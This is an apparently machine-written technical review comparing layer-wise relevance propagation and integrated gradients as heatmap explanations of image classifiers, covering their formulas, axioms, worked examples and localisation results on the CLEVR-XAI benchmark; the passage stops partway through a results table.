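# Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients compared as explanations of image classifiers

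## How the two methods produce a heatmap

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "tiger cat" or "basketball". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and inspecting the weights does not reveal which pixels led to a particular label. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients (IG) are two methods for identifying those pixels, one image at a time. Researchers from Berlin, Seoul and Singapore introduced LRP in 2015, and three researchers at Google introduced IG in 2017.

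Both methods produce a heatmap that gives each pixel a score, called its relevance, for how much it contributed to the network's output for one class. Positive relevance marks evidence for the class and negative relevance marks evidence against it, often printed in red and blue respectively. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) explains that LRP and IG solve the same problem of dividing one output score among the pixels. They compute the shares quite differently, and each leaves several choices to the user.

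### Logits and gradients

An image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one (the softmax step). Both methods usually divide up the logit of one class rather than its probability. The choice matters a little because the probability of "cat" also depends on the logits of all the other classes, so a pixel can raise it just by lowering the logit for "dog".

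A linear model's logit is easy to divide among the pixels. If the logit of class $c$ is $\sum_i w_{ic}x_i + b_c$, where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, then pixel $i$ contributed $w_{ic}x_i$. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to recordings of people walking, introduces the method as a generalisation of this case.

A deep network has no single weight per pixel because it has many layers with non-linear functions between them. The most common of these functions is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The nearest substitute for the weight is the gradient, which measures how fast the logit would change if a given pixel's value changed slightly. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value gives a simple heatmap called Gradient × Input.

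*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, shows how Gradient × Input fails on a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so Gradient × Input assigns the input no relevance, even though only that input could have raised the output.

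### Integrated gradients

The remedy in IG is to take gradients along the whole way from a reference image to the actual one. The reference is the baseline image $x'$, and the relevance of pixel $i$ is

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt ,$$

where $F$ is the output under explanation. No one can solve this integral exactly for a real network, so in practice a sum over $m$ integration steps replaces it:

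$$R_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a baseline image, for example an all-black picture.
2. Make $m$ copies of the image that run in equal steps from the baseline to the original. With a black baseline these look like one photograph at rising brightness.
3. Run each copy through the network and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel.
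4. Average the $m$ gradients, pixel by pixel.
5. Multiply each average by the difference between the pixel's value in the image and its value in the baseline.

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 between the input and the baseline gives 1, the full change in the output. Five integration steps give only 0.8, and 101 steps give 0.99.

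A user can check for this kind of error because the exact relevances always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference, and they advise using more steps when it isn't that close. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, increased the number of steps per image from 300 to as many as 30,000 until the error fell below 1%, and excluded the images where it never did.

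The baseline is harder to choose. Since relevance measures the change from the baseline to the image, the baseline should contain nothing that the network recognises. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline with a class score near zero, but they note that this is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly so that its "elephant" score is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the microscope would leave traces in the heatmap. They choose a black image. They think random noise would also lack any signal, but that black may give cleaner edges. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred version of the image as other common choices.

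A pixel with the same value as the baseline gets zero relevance because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula is zero. A black baseline therefore gives no relevance to the black pixels of a black cat, however much the network relied on them. Arras and colleagues measured the share of the heatmap that fell on the one object that mattered in computer-rendered scenes with a grey background. For IG, this share was 0.71 with the average colour as the baseline and 0.27 with black.

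A grey baseline pushes the relevance of a grey background towards zero whether or not the network used the background. Part of the gain from using the average colour may therefore come from how the baseline enters the calculation, so it seems too early to conclude that the average colour is simply the better baseline.

The phrase "zero baseline" is ambiguous. Arras and colleagues scaled pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so an image of zeros is black. Many networks expect inputs with the average colour already subtracted, so for them an image of zeros is the average colour. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) states that the zero baseline in its experiments is the colour mean.

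### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the class score as a fixed quantity and divide it layer by layer, from the output back to the pixels. LRP needs no baseline image or altered copies of the image. It takes one modified backward pass, while IG takes one ordinary backward pass per integration step.

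The user first sets the relevance of the output neuron for the chosen class to its logit. In the layer below, each neuron $i$ had sent a contribution $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, where $a_i$ is its activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection. Neuron $j$ added up what it received, plus a constant $b_j$ (the bias), to get $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. The most basic propagation rule runs this in reverse and returns relevance in proportion to the contributions:

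$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

The sum over $j$ is there because a neuron usually feeds several neurons above it and collects a portion from each. ReLUs leave the relevance unchanged on the way back. The same step repeats until it reaches the pixels. Apart from what the biases absorb, every layer holds the same total:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{i} R_i^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i} R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p .$$

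The basic rule has a weakness where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Take a neuron with relevance 4 and contributions of 5, 2 and −6.9. They add up to 0.1, and the rule returns relevances of 200, 80 and −276. The ε-rule prevents this with a small constant in the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

The drawback is that the constant ε absorbs some relevance, and a larger ε absorbs more. Its value differs widely between papers. The hyperbolic-network paper uses 0.000001, Arras and colleagues use 0.001, and *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses 1.

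A second way out is to handle positive and negative contributions separately. The αβ-rule of Bach and colleagues gives the positive ones a total weight of α and the negative ones a total weight of β, with $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 yields the α1β0-rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+} + b_j^{+}}\,R_j ,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The literature has several names for it. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) treats it as the $z^+$-rule, and used in every layer it coincides with the method Excitation Backprop. Between the ε-rule and the α1β0-rule lies the γ-rule, which *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) writes as

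$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k \big(z_{kj} + \gamma z_{kj}^{+}\big)}\,R_j .$$

With γ at zero this is the basic rule without a bias, and as γ grows it approaches the α1β0-rule.

The differences between the rules are easiest to see on a single neuron. Suppose it has relevance 4, no bias, and three inputs that contribute 5, 2 and −3. The flat rule in the last row ignores the contributions and gives every input the same share.

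| Rule | Input contributing 5 | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing −3 | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 5.00 | 2.00 | −3.00 | 4.00 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 4.00 | 1.60 | −2.40 | 3.20 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 4.35 | 1.74 | −2.09 | 4.00 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 5.71 | 2.29 | −4.00 | 4.00 |
| α1β0-rule | 2.86 | 1.14 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Flat rule | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.00 |

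A deep network repeats such a step a dozen times or more, so the differences compound.

#### The input layer

Pixels need separate treatment because the rules above give no relevance to a pixel with a value of zero, even though that value represents a colour. Which colour it represents depends on the preprocessing, whereas an activation of zero after a ReLU always means that the neuron did not respond.

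Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derive a replacement, the box rule, from the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, $l_i$ and $h_i$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^{+} - h_i w_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k \big(x_k w_{kj} - l_k w_{kj}^{+} - h_k w_{kj}^{-}\big)}\,R_j .$$

Here $w^{+}$ and $w^{-}$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. The rule measures how far the pixel lies above its minimum when the weight is positive, and how far it lies below its maximum when the weight is negative. A black pixel can therefore receive relevance if the network responds to darkness.

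The alternative is to use the flat rule in the first layer. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) describes this as an established practice that stops the heatmap from depending on how the user normalised the pixel values and makes it smoother and easier to read, but slightly less accurate.

#### Composites

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer et al., 2019) describes why practitioners gave this up. Applying the basic rule in every layer of a ReLU network gives the same heatmap as Gradient × Input, which becomes very noisy in deep networks. Applying the α1β0-rule in every layer gives clean heatmaps, but they look much the same for every class. A composite assigns different rules to different layers,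 usually the ε-rule in the fully connected layers near the output, an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers (which apply small filters across the image), and the flat rule or the box rule at the input. Networks with attention layers need further rules.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues, who include three of the inventors of LRP (Binder, Samek and Lapuschkin, formerly Bach), measured how much the choice of LRP rules matters. They computed the share of positive relevance that falls inside the bounding box, the rectangle annotators had drawn around the object. They tested CaffeNet on roughly 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007 and the deeper VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.

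| Setting of LRP | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet | VGG-16, objects up to a quarter of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule in every layer | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| α1β0-rule in every layer | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Composite with α = 2 and flat input rule | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

The composite does best in every column, though only barely on ImageNet as a whole. The order of the two uniform settings differs between the networks. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the basic rule's poor result on ImageNet to the depth of VGG-16, and the α1β0-rule's poor result on Pascal VOC to photographs that show several kinds of object. But on the network that Arras and colleagues tested, the α1β0-rule in all hidden layers with the box rule at the input did at least as well as the composite.

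LRP is a family of methods. Bach and colleagues originally defined it as a set of constraints, chiefly that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and many algorithms satisfy them. The constraints alone do not guarantee a sensible heatmap. Montavon and colleagues point out that giving the entire score to the first pixel of every image would still conserve the total. A statement that LRP performed better or worse than IG means little unless the reader knows which LRP rules were applied in which layers, and which baseline and how many integration steps were used for IG. Sarpong and Commey argue the same for attribution methods in general and propose a ten-item reporting checklist.

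The paper on hyperbolic networks, which compute in curved space, reports its settings for both methods in full in only a few lines. For LRP, it uses the box rule in the first layer, the γ-rule with γ = 0.25 in the other convolutional layers, and the ε-rule in the classifier and for average pooling. For IG, it uses the colour-mean baseline, 128 integration steps and a sum over colour channels.

### Colour channels and negative relevance

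Channel pooling is also a setting. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and both methods assign relevance to each. Channel pooling merges the three relevance scores into one. Montavon and colleagues add them up because they care about pixels, not colours. Researchers haven't agreed on a way to pool the scores, and Arras and colleagues tried ten.

If one pixel has channel relevances of 3, −2 and 1, and another has 1, 1 and 1, adding the values ranks the second pixel higher, by 3 to 2. Squaring the values before adding them ranks the first higher, by 14 to 3.

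Squaring can also raise a localisation score, which measures how much of a heatmap's relevance lies on the object. If ten pixels on the object have relevance 3 each and thirty pixels elsewhere have relevance 1 each, half of the total lies on the object. Squaring raises that share to three quarters without changing the order of the pixels. Arras and colleagues picked the best pooling for each method on the benchmark itself, and for the share of relevance on the object, the best pooling for both LRP and IG used squares. Their numbers are therefore best cases and should not be compared with numbers from studies that used plain sums.

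Negative relevance raises a similar problem, since a share of a total makes little sense when some parts are negative. Kohlbrenner and colleagues count only positive relevance in their ratio. Squaring relevance or taking its absolute value counts evidence against the class as evidence of importance. Suppose a heatmap assigns relevance 5 to the object, and 1 and −4 to two regions outside it. Dropping the negative relevance gives a localisation score of 0.83, while taking absolute values gives 0.50.

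IG heatmaps normally contain both positive and negative values. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades eye disease, the insides of the lesions received negative values and the rims positive ones. LRP with the α1β0-rule in every layer produces no negative values if the logit is positive. If the logit is negative, the sign of the whole heatmap flips.

### Localisation and faithfulness

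Most tests that compare LRP with IG measure localisation, which is whether the relevance lies on the right object. They need a ground-truth mask, the set of pixels that a benchmark defines as relevant to the decision. Users of an explanation instead want to know about faithfulness, which is whether the heatmap reflects what the classifier actually used. The two coincide only if the classifier used the object and nothing else.

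Image classifiers often rely on more than the object they name. In an example from Chormai and colleagues, the "basketball" logit of a VGG-16 network draws on the court, the players' outfits and their faces as well as on the ball. A heatmap that highlights the court would be correct, but it would get a low localisation score when compared with a mask of the ball. Sundararajan and colleagues report a milder case in which integrated gradients marks the leaf under a butterfly. Arras and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers label an empty green landscape "herd of sheep" and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A heatmap that highlights areas outside the object may therefore be a bad explanation, or a good explanation of a classifier that relied on the background, and the localisation score is equally low in both cases.

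Arras and colleagues give an example from a network that answers questions about rendered scenes. When asked what colour the rubber ball was, the network answered "brown", but the ball was yellow. The scene also contained a small brown cylinder, and the heatmaps suggest that the network had used the cylinder. All eleven heatmaps they show, including those from LRP and IG, scored 0.0 against the mask of the ball. They therefore excluded wrong answers from their comparison.

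A high score on a localisation test can also be misleading, because objects in photographs tend to be in the middle. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing to the centre does well on some of these tests.

Benchmark builders have tried to check whether the classifier relies on the object itself. Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or its surroundings with the average colour and found that the logit fell more sharply when they covered the object, especially if it was small. This supports the use of bounding boxes on average, but it does not show that the classifier relied on the object in any single photograph. Arras and colleagues went further and used scenes designed so that the background carries no information.

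One could also test faithfulness directly by altering the pixels with the highest relevance and measuring how far the class score drops. However, the altered images are unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would separate the faults of a heatmap from those of the network or the altered images, so they turned to formal requirements that any method of dividing up a score should meet.

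## What mathematical analysis predicts for each method

Anyone can check on paper whether a method meets a formal requirement, without a ground-truth mask or altered images. Sundararajan and colleagues chose two requirements, which they call axioms, that they thought every method should satisfy. They argued that most earlier methods break at least one, and they designed IG to satisfy both.

### Axioms for dividing up a score

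The first axiom is sensitivity. If an image differs from the baseline in only one pixel and the network's output also differs, that pixel must get non-zero relevance. Gradient × Input violates this axiom for the one-input function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$.

The second requirement, implementation invariance, is that a method must give the same heatmap for two networks if they give the same output for every possible input. Networks often have more weights than their function requires, so two training runs can end with different weights that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues think the heatmap should not depend on which run produced the network. Gradients meet this requirement because the slope of a function doesn't depend on how the function is written. IG averages gradients, so it meets the requirement too.

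IG also satisfies completeness, meaning that its relevances add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if $x$ and $x'$ differ in only one pixel, that pixel's relevance must equal the whole change in the output.

LRP's counterpart to the completeness property of IG is layer-wise conservation, which is stricter in one way because the total must stay the same in every layer, not just at the pixels. The totals also differ. If the logit is 12 for the image and 2 for the baseline, IG divides up the difference of 10, while LRP divides up the full 12, less whatever the biases and ε absorb.

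The axioms narrow the choice of method but don't settle it. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing showing that only methods that add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the image always satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two further axioms. One is linearity, which requires the heatmap for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their heatmaps. The other requires zero relevance for any pixel that the function does not depend on. Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that the straight path used by IG is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

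Averages over several paths can also satisfy all these axioms. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output is 1, and IG assigns all of it to $x_1$. Another method switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

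The same function shows a limit on heatmaps in general. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, setting $x_2$ to zero also lowers it by 1, and so does setting both to zero. No pair of scores can match all three effects, because scores of 1 and 1 would predict a drop of 2 when both inputs are set to zero. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) prove more generally that five methods, including IG and LRP with the ε-rule, can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the network behaves like a linear model.

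### The basic LRP rule and the gradient

In ReLU networks, the basic LRP rule (the ε-rule with ε = 0) matches Gradient × Input. Ancona and colleagues credit earlier proofs of this to Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) and Kindermans and colleagues (2016).

The proof is short. Write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times some factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. An active ReLU neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so the two cancel in the basic rule:

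$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_j c_j = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\,c_j .$$

An inactive neuron has zero relevance, so the factor for neuron $i$ is $c_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij} c_j$, which is also the formula for computing a gradient layer by layer. Both calculations start with 1 at the logit, so the factor at each pixel is the gradient of the logit with respect to that pixel. The pixel's relevance is its value times this gradient.

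The result holds under four conditions:

- ε is zero. A small ε gives a similar heatmap, but not an identical one.
- The total $z_j$ includes the bias.
- Every layer uses the basic rule, including the first. Composites do not meet this condition.
- The network has no non-linear activation functions other than ReLUs. In general the ε-rule uses the ratio of a function's output to its input where the gradient uses its slope. For an active ReLU both are 1. For a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the ratio at an input of 0.01 is about 50 and the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule gave no meaningful heatmaps for networks with sigmoids.

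The equivalence corrects two claims about LRP in the paper that introduced IG. Sundararajan and colleagues write that LRP avoids the failure of sensitivity, but in a ReLU network with biases the basic rule fails exactly where Gradient × Input does. They also write that LRP violates implementation invariance. Their example consists of two networks that compute the same function:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

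At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the basic rule gives relevances of 3 and −1 in both networks, as it must if it equals Gradient × Input. Leaving the biases out of the totals changes the relevances to 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and to 2 and −1 in the second, so the heatmaps differ. The objection therefore holds for some versions of LRP but not for the basic rule.

#### Gradient shattering

Because the basic rule is equal to Gradient × Input, its explanations can be noisy in deep networks, where gradients can vary erratically between similar inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this variation in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using small networks with one input, one output, random weights and 200 ReLU neurons per layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers,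 the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

The gradients for two inputs become less correlated with depth because the inputs activate different neurons. In a model where half of the neurons active for one input are also active for another, the share of common routes through the network halves with every layer. The correlation between the two gradients is therefore $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers, or about 0.00002 after 16. It falls much more slowly in ResNets, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output. In ResNets with batch normalisation, which keeps activations on a similar scale, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, to about 0.25 after 16 layers.

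Gradient × Input multiplies the image by just one of these gradients. Kohlbrenner and colleagues blame gradient shattering for the overly complex heatmaps that the basic rule produces on VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

The proof covers only fully connected networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen during training. The rate of $1/2^L$ should therefore not be applied to a trained classifier, though the contrast between plain networks and ResNets may well still hold.

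### One function written as two networks

A function with one input is enough to show what each method depends on. Network A computes $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$, and network B, the earlier example, computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. The two networks give the same output for every $x \geq 0$, and at $x = 2$ both output 1.

**Integrated gradients.** With a baseline of 0, $x$ gets a relevance of 1, as before. With a baseline of 1, the output is constant along the whole path, so $x$ gets 0. Both networks give the same results.

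In network A, the two hidden neurons have activations 2 and 1 and contribute 2 and −1 to the output, so the basic rule gives them relevances of 2 and −1. The first neuron has no bias and passes its relevance of 2 to $x$. The second neuron's activation is $2 - 1 = 1$, with 2 coming from $x$ and −1 from the bias. It therefore passes $\tfrac{2}{1} \times (-1) = -2$ to $x$ and $\tfrac{-1}{1} \times (-1) = 1$ to the bias. In total, $x$ gets 0 and the bias gets 1.

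In network B, the hidden neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(1 - 2) = 0$ and contributes nothing. The basic rule therefore gives the output bias the full relevance of 1, and $x$ again gets 0.

In network A, the α1β0-rule ignores the negative contribution of the second neuron, so the first neuron gets the whole relevance of 1 and passes it to $x$. In network B, the only positive contribution to the output is the bias, so $x$ gets 0.

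| Method | Relevance of $x$ in network A | Relevance of $x$ in network B |
|---|---|---|
| IG, baseline 0 | 1 | 1 |
| IG, baseline 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, α1β0-rule | 1 | 0 |

IG depends on the baseline, and LRP with the α1β0-rule depends on how the network implements the function. The function determines neither the baseline nor the implementation. Neither IG result is an error, because raising $x$ from a baseline of 0 to 2 changes the output, while raising it from a baseline of 1 to 2 does not.

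It is debatable whether LRP's dependence on the network's structure is a fault. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, who include several developers of LRP, observe in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* that such methods explain a prediction as messages passed between neurons, so the network's structure affects the explanation by design. This is reasonable if the user wants to know how a particular network reached its output, but harder to defend if rewriting the network without changing any prediction moves the relevance to other pixels.

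The α1β0-rule can also give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. In $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, the two $x_2$ terms cancel. When both inputs are 1, the rule still splits the relevance equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, because it ignores the negative term.

| Property | IG | LRP, basic rule in a ReLU network | LRP, α1β0-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel relevances add up to | output minus output at the baseline | logit minus the share of the biases | logit minus the share of positive biases |
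| Sensitivity | yes | not if there are biases | not if there are biases |
| Same heatmap for equivalent networks | yes | yes | no |
| Zero relevance for inputs without influence | yes | yes | no |

### Problems along the path of integrated gradients

Shattering also affects IG, since every integration step uses a gradient. Averaging should remove some of the noise, but Ancona and colleagues still saw high-frequency noise in the heatmaps of all the gradient-based methods, including IG, that they ran on Inception V3, a deep image classifier. Erratic gradients also make the integral harder to approximate, which may be why Arras and colleagues needed so many steps for some images.

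A second concern about IG is that, with a black baseline, the darkest altered copies of the image probably resemble little in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about the rival method that switches inputs one at a time, but not about IG. Their reason is that the rival method mixes pixels of the image with pixels of the baseline. IG's copies are less strange than such mixtures, but the concern seems to apply to them too.

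In the one-input example, all of the relevance came from the first half of the path, where the output was still rising. If a classifier similarly recognised a cat at a tenth of normal brightness and its logit hardly changed after that, the IG heatmap would mostly describe how the network responds to nearly black pictures.

The factor $x_i - x'_i$ removes relevance from pixels that match the baseline and also multiplies the average gradient by the image's own contrast. Ancona and colleagues note that multiplying by the input often makes heatmaps sharper, and that nobody knows how much of this sharpness comes from the image itself. A heatmap that traces an object's outline is therefore weak evidence that the network used the outline.

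### Deep Taylor Decomposition

IG has its axioms, and LRP has a theory of its own, the Deep Taylor Decomposition of Montavon and colleagues. It starts from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line. If the function is zero at that point, called the root point $\tilde{x}$, then

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

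and each term of the sum can serve as the relevance of one pixel. The root point plays much the same role as a baseline image in IG. Finding a good one for an entire network is difficult, and the gradient there may be noisy. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one neuron at a time, working from the output back to the pixels.

Root points are easy to find for a single ReLU neuron, and each way of choosing one yields a different propagation rule. For example, a neuron with no bias, weights of 2 and −1, and inputs of 3 and 2 has an activation of $6 - 2 = 4$, and its relevance is also 4. Every point where the weighted sum is zero is a root point. The relevance of each input is its weight times the difference between the input's value and its value at the chosen root point.

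| Root point | Relevance of the first input | Relevance of the second input | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 2.8), the nearest one | 3.2 | 0.8 | $w^2$-rule |
| (1, 2), reached by lowering only inputs with positive weights | 4 | 0 | α1β0-rule |
| (0, 0), reached by shrinking all inputs equally | 6 | −2 | basic rule |

All three rows add up to 4, so conservation is no basis for choosing among them. The table also shows that LRP has reference points. They differ from neuron to neuron, and the user chooses them indirectly by choosing a rule.

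A deep network requires one more assumption, because the relevance of a hidden neuron depends on all the layers above it. Montavon and colleagues treat this relevance as the neuron's activation times a positive constant. The constant then cancels, and the rules for a single neuron apply in every layer.

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022), who developed neither LRP nor IG, dispute that this justifies LRP. Their first objection is that the rules do not ensure a suitable root point. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the expansion is exact only if the root point lies on the same piece as the input. They tested 1,000 random inputs on an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons. With the γ-rule at γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, where the theory requires 100%. About 14% of the root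 points produced the same output as the input, so they could not explain the output at all.

The counterexample uses a tiny network with random weights. Sixt and Landgraf argue that this is enough to refute a general claim, and that larger networks have many more linear pieces.

Their second objection concerns how the root points respond to small changes in the input. They prove that if the root points stay fixed, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the distance between image and root point, which brings back the gradient that the decomposition was supposed to avoid. If the root points move with the input, the result depends on how they move. The theory hardly restricts this movement, so a suitable choice of root points could justify any heatmap.

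I would not read the dilemma as evidence that LRP heatmaps are bad, since a rule can work well without a proof behind it. -->

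## Tests on synthetic images where the relevant object is known

LRP's rules come without a proof, so experiments have to test whether they work. Such experiments are hard to run with photographs because nobody knows for certain which pixels the classifier used. Rendered scenes make them easier, since the program that draws a scene also records where every object is and which objects determine the correct answer. Arras and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin built such a benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, and used it to compare LRP, IG and nine other methods.

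### Scenes and questions in CLEVR-XAI

CLEVR is a collection of rendered scenes with questions that test visual reasoning. Arras and colleagues used its image generator to make 10,000 new scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects on a grey plane. The objects are cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials, and they often partly hide one another.

The network receives an image and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and picks one of 28 possible answers, which are its classes. LRP and IG divide up the logit of the answer the network gave, and the heatmap covers only the image.

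The classifier is a Relation Network, a design that compares places in the image two at a time:

1. Four convolutional layers turn the image, scaled to 128 × 128 pixels, into a small grid of features.
2. A recurrent network reads the question and turns it into a list of numbers.
3. Four fully connected layers process every pair of grid positions together with the question.
4. The network adds up the results for all pairs, and three more fully connected layers compute the 28 logits.

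Arras and colleagues chose question answering because an ordinary image classifier shares nearly all its computation across classes, which separate only in the last layer. In CLEVR-XAI the question enters halfway through the network. Two questions about the same scene can have different relevant objects, so a method that highlights whatever stands out cannot get both right.

The 39,761 simple questions each ask for the shape, colour, size or material of one object, without referring to any other object. The network answers 98.2% of them correctly. Each question has two ground-truth masks, one covering only the target object and one covering all objects in the scene.

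The other 100,000 questions are complex. They involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations, and the network gets 93.3% of them right. It is less obvious which objects matter here. The CLEVR generator stores every question as a short program of up to 24 steps, most of which select some of the objects, and Arras and colleagues built the masks from these selections. For a question about objects of the same size as the one shiny sphere, the masks are:

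- **Unique:** only the object that the question singles out, the sphere.
- **Unique first-non-empty:** the sphere and the last group that the program selects before it computes the answer, here the other small objects.
- **Union:** every object selected at any step, which adds a large shiny cylinder.
- **All objects:** everything except the background.

### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

Arras and colleagues use two localisation scores. Both require channel pooling first, so that every pixel has a single relevance that is not negative. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies inside the mask $M$:

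$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p} .$$

Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If the mask contains $K$ pixels, it is the fraction of the $K$ most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_{\text{top }K} \cap M|}{K} .$$

In a hypothetical image of ten pixels, the three pixels in the mask have relevances of 8, 3 and 1, and the seven outside have 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The relevances in the mask add up to 12, out of 20 for the whole image, so the mass accuracy is 0.60. The three most relevant pixels have relevances of 8, 4 and 3, and two of them are in the mask, so the rank accuracy is 0.67.

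Rank accuracy is less sensitive than mass accuracy to a few extreme pixels. If the outside pixel with relevance 4 had 40 instead, the mass accuracy would drop to 0.21, but the rank accuracy would stay at 0.67. Squaring all the relevances, which can inflate the mass accuracy as shown earlier, would not change the rank accuracy either.

Rank accuracy can be low even for a correct heatmap, because it reaches 1 only if the heatmap's top pixels fill the whole object. If the network recognises a cube by its edges, a correct heatmap that marks only the edges gets a mass accuracy of 1 but a lower rank accuracy.

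### Results by question and mask

The table gives the average scores of LRP and IG, each in its best setting. LRP uses the α1β0-rule in all hidden layers and the box rule at the input, and IG uses the average colour as the baseline. All rows cover only correctly answered questions, and the rows for complex questions also exclude those that involve counting.

| Questions | Mask | Objects in the mask, on average | Mass: LRP | Mass: IG | Rank: LRP | Rank: IG |
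|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Target | 1 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Simple, confident answer | Target | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Simple, large target | Target | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
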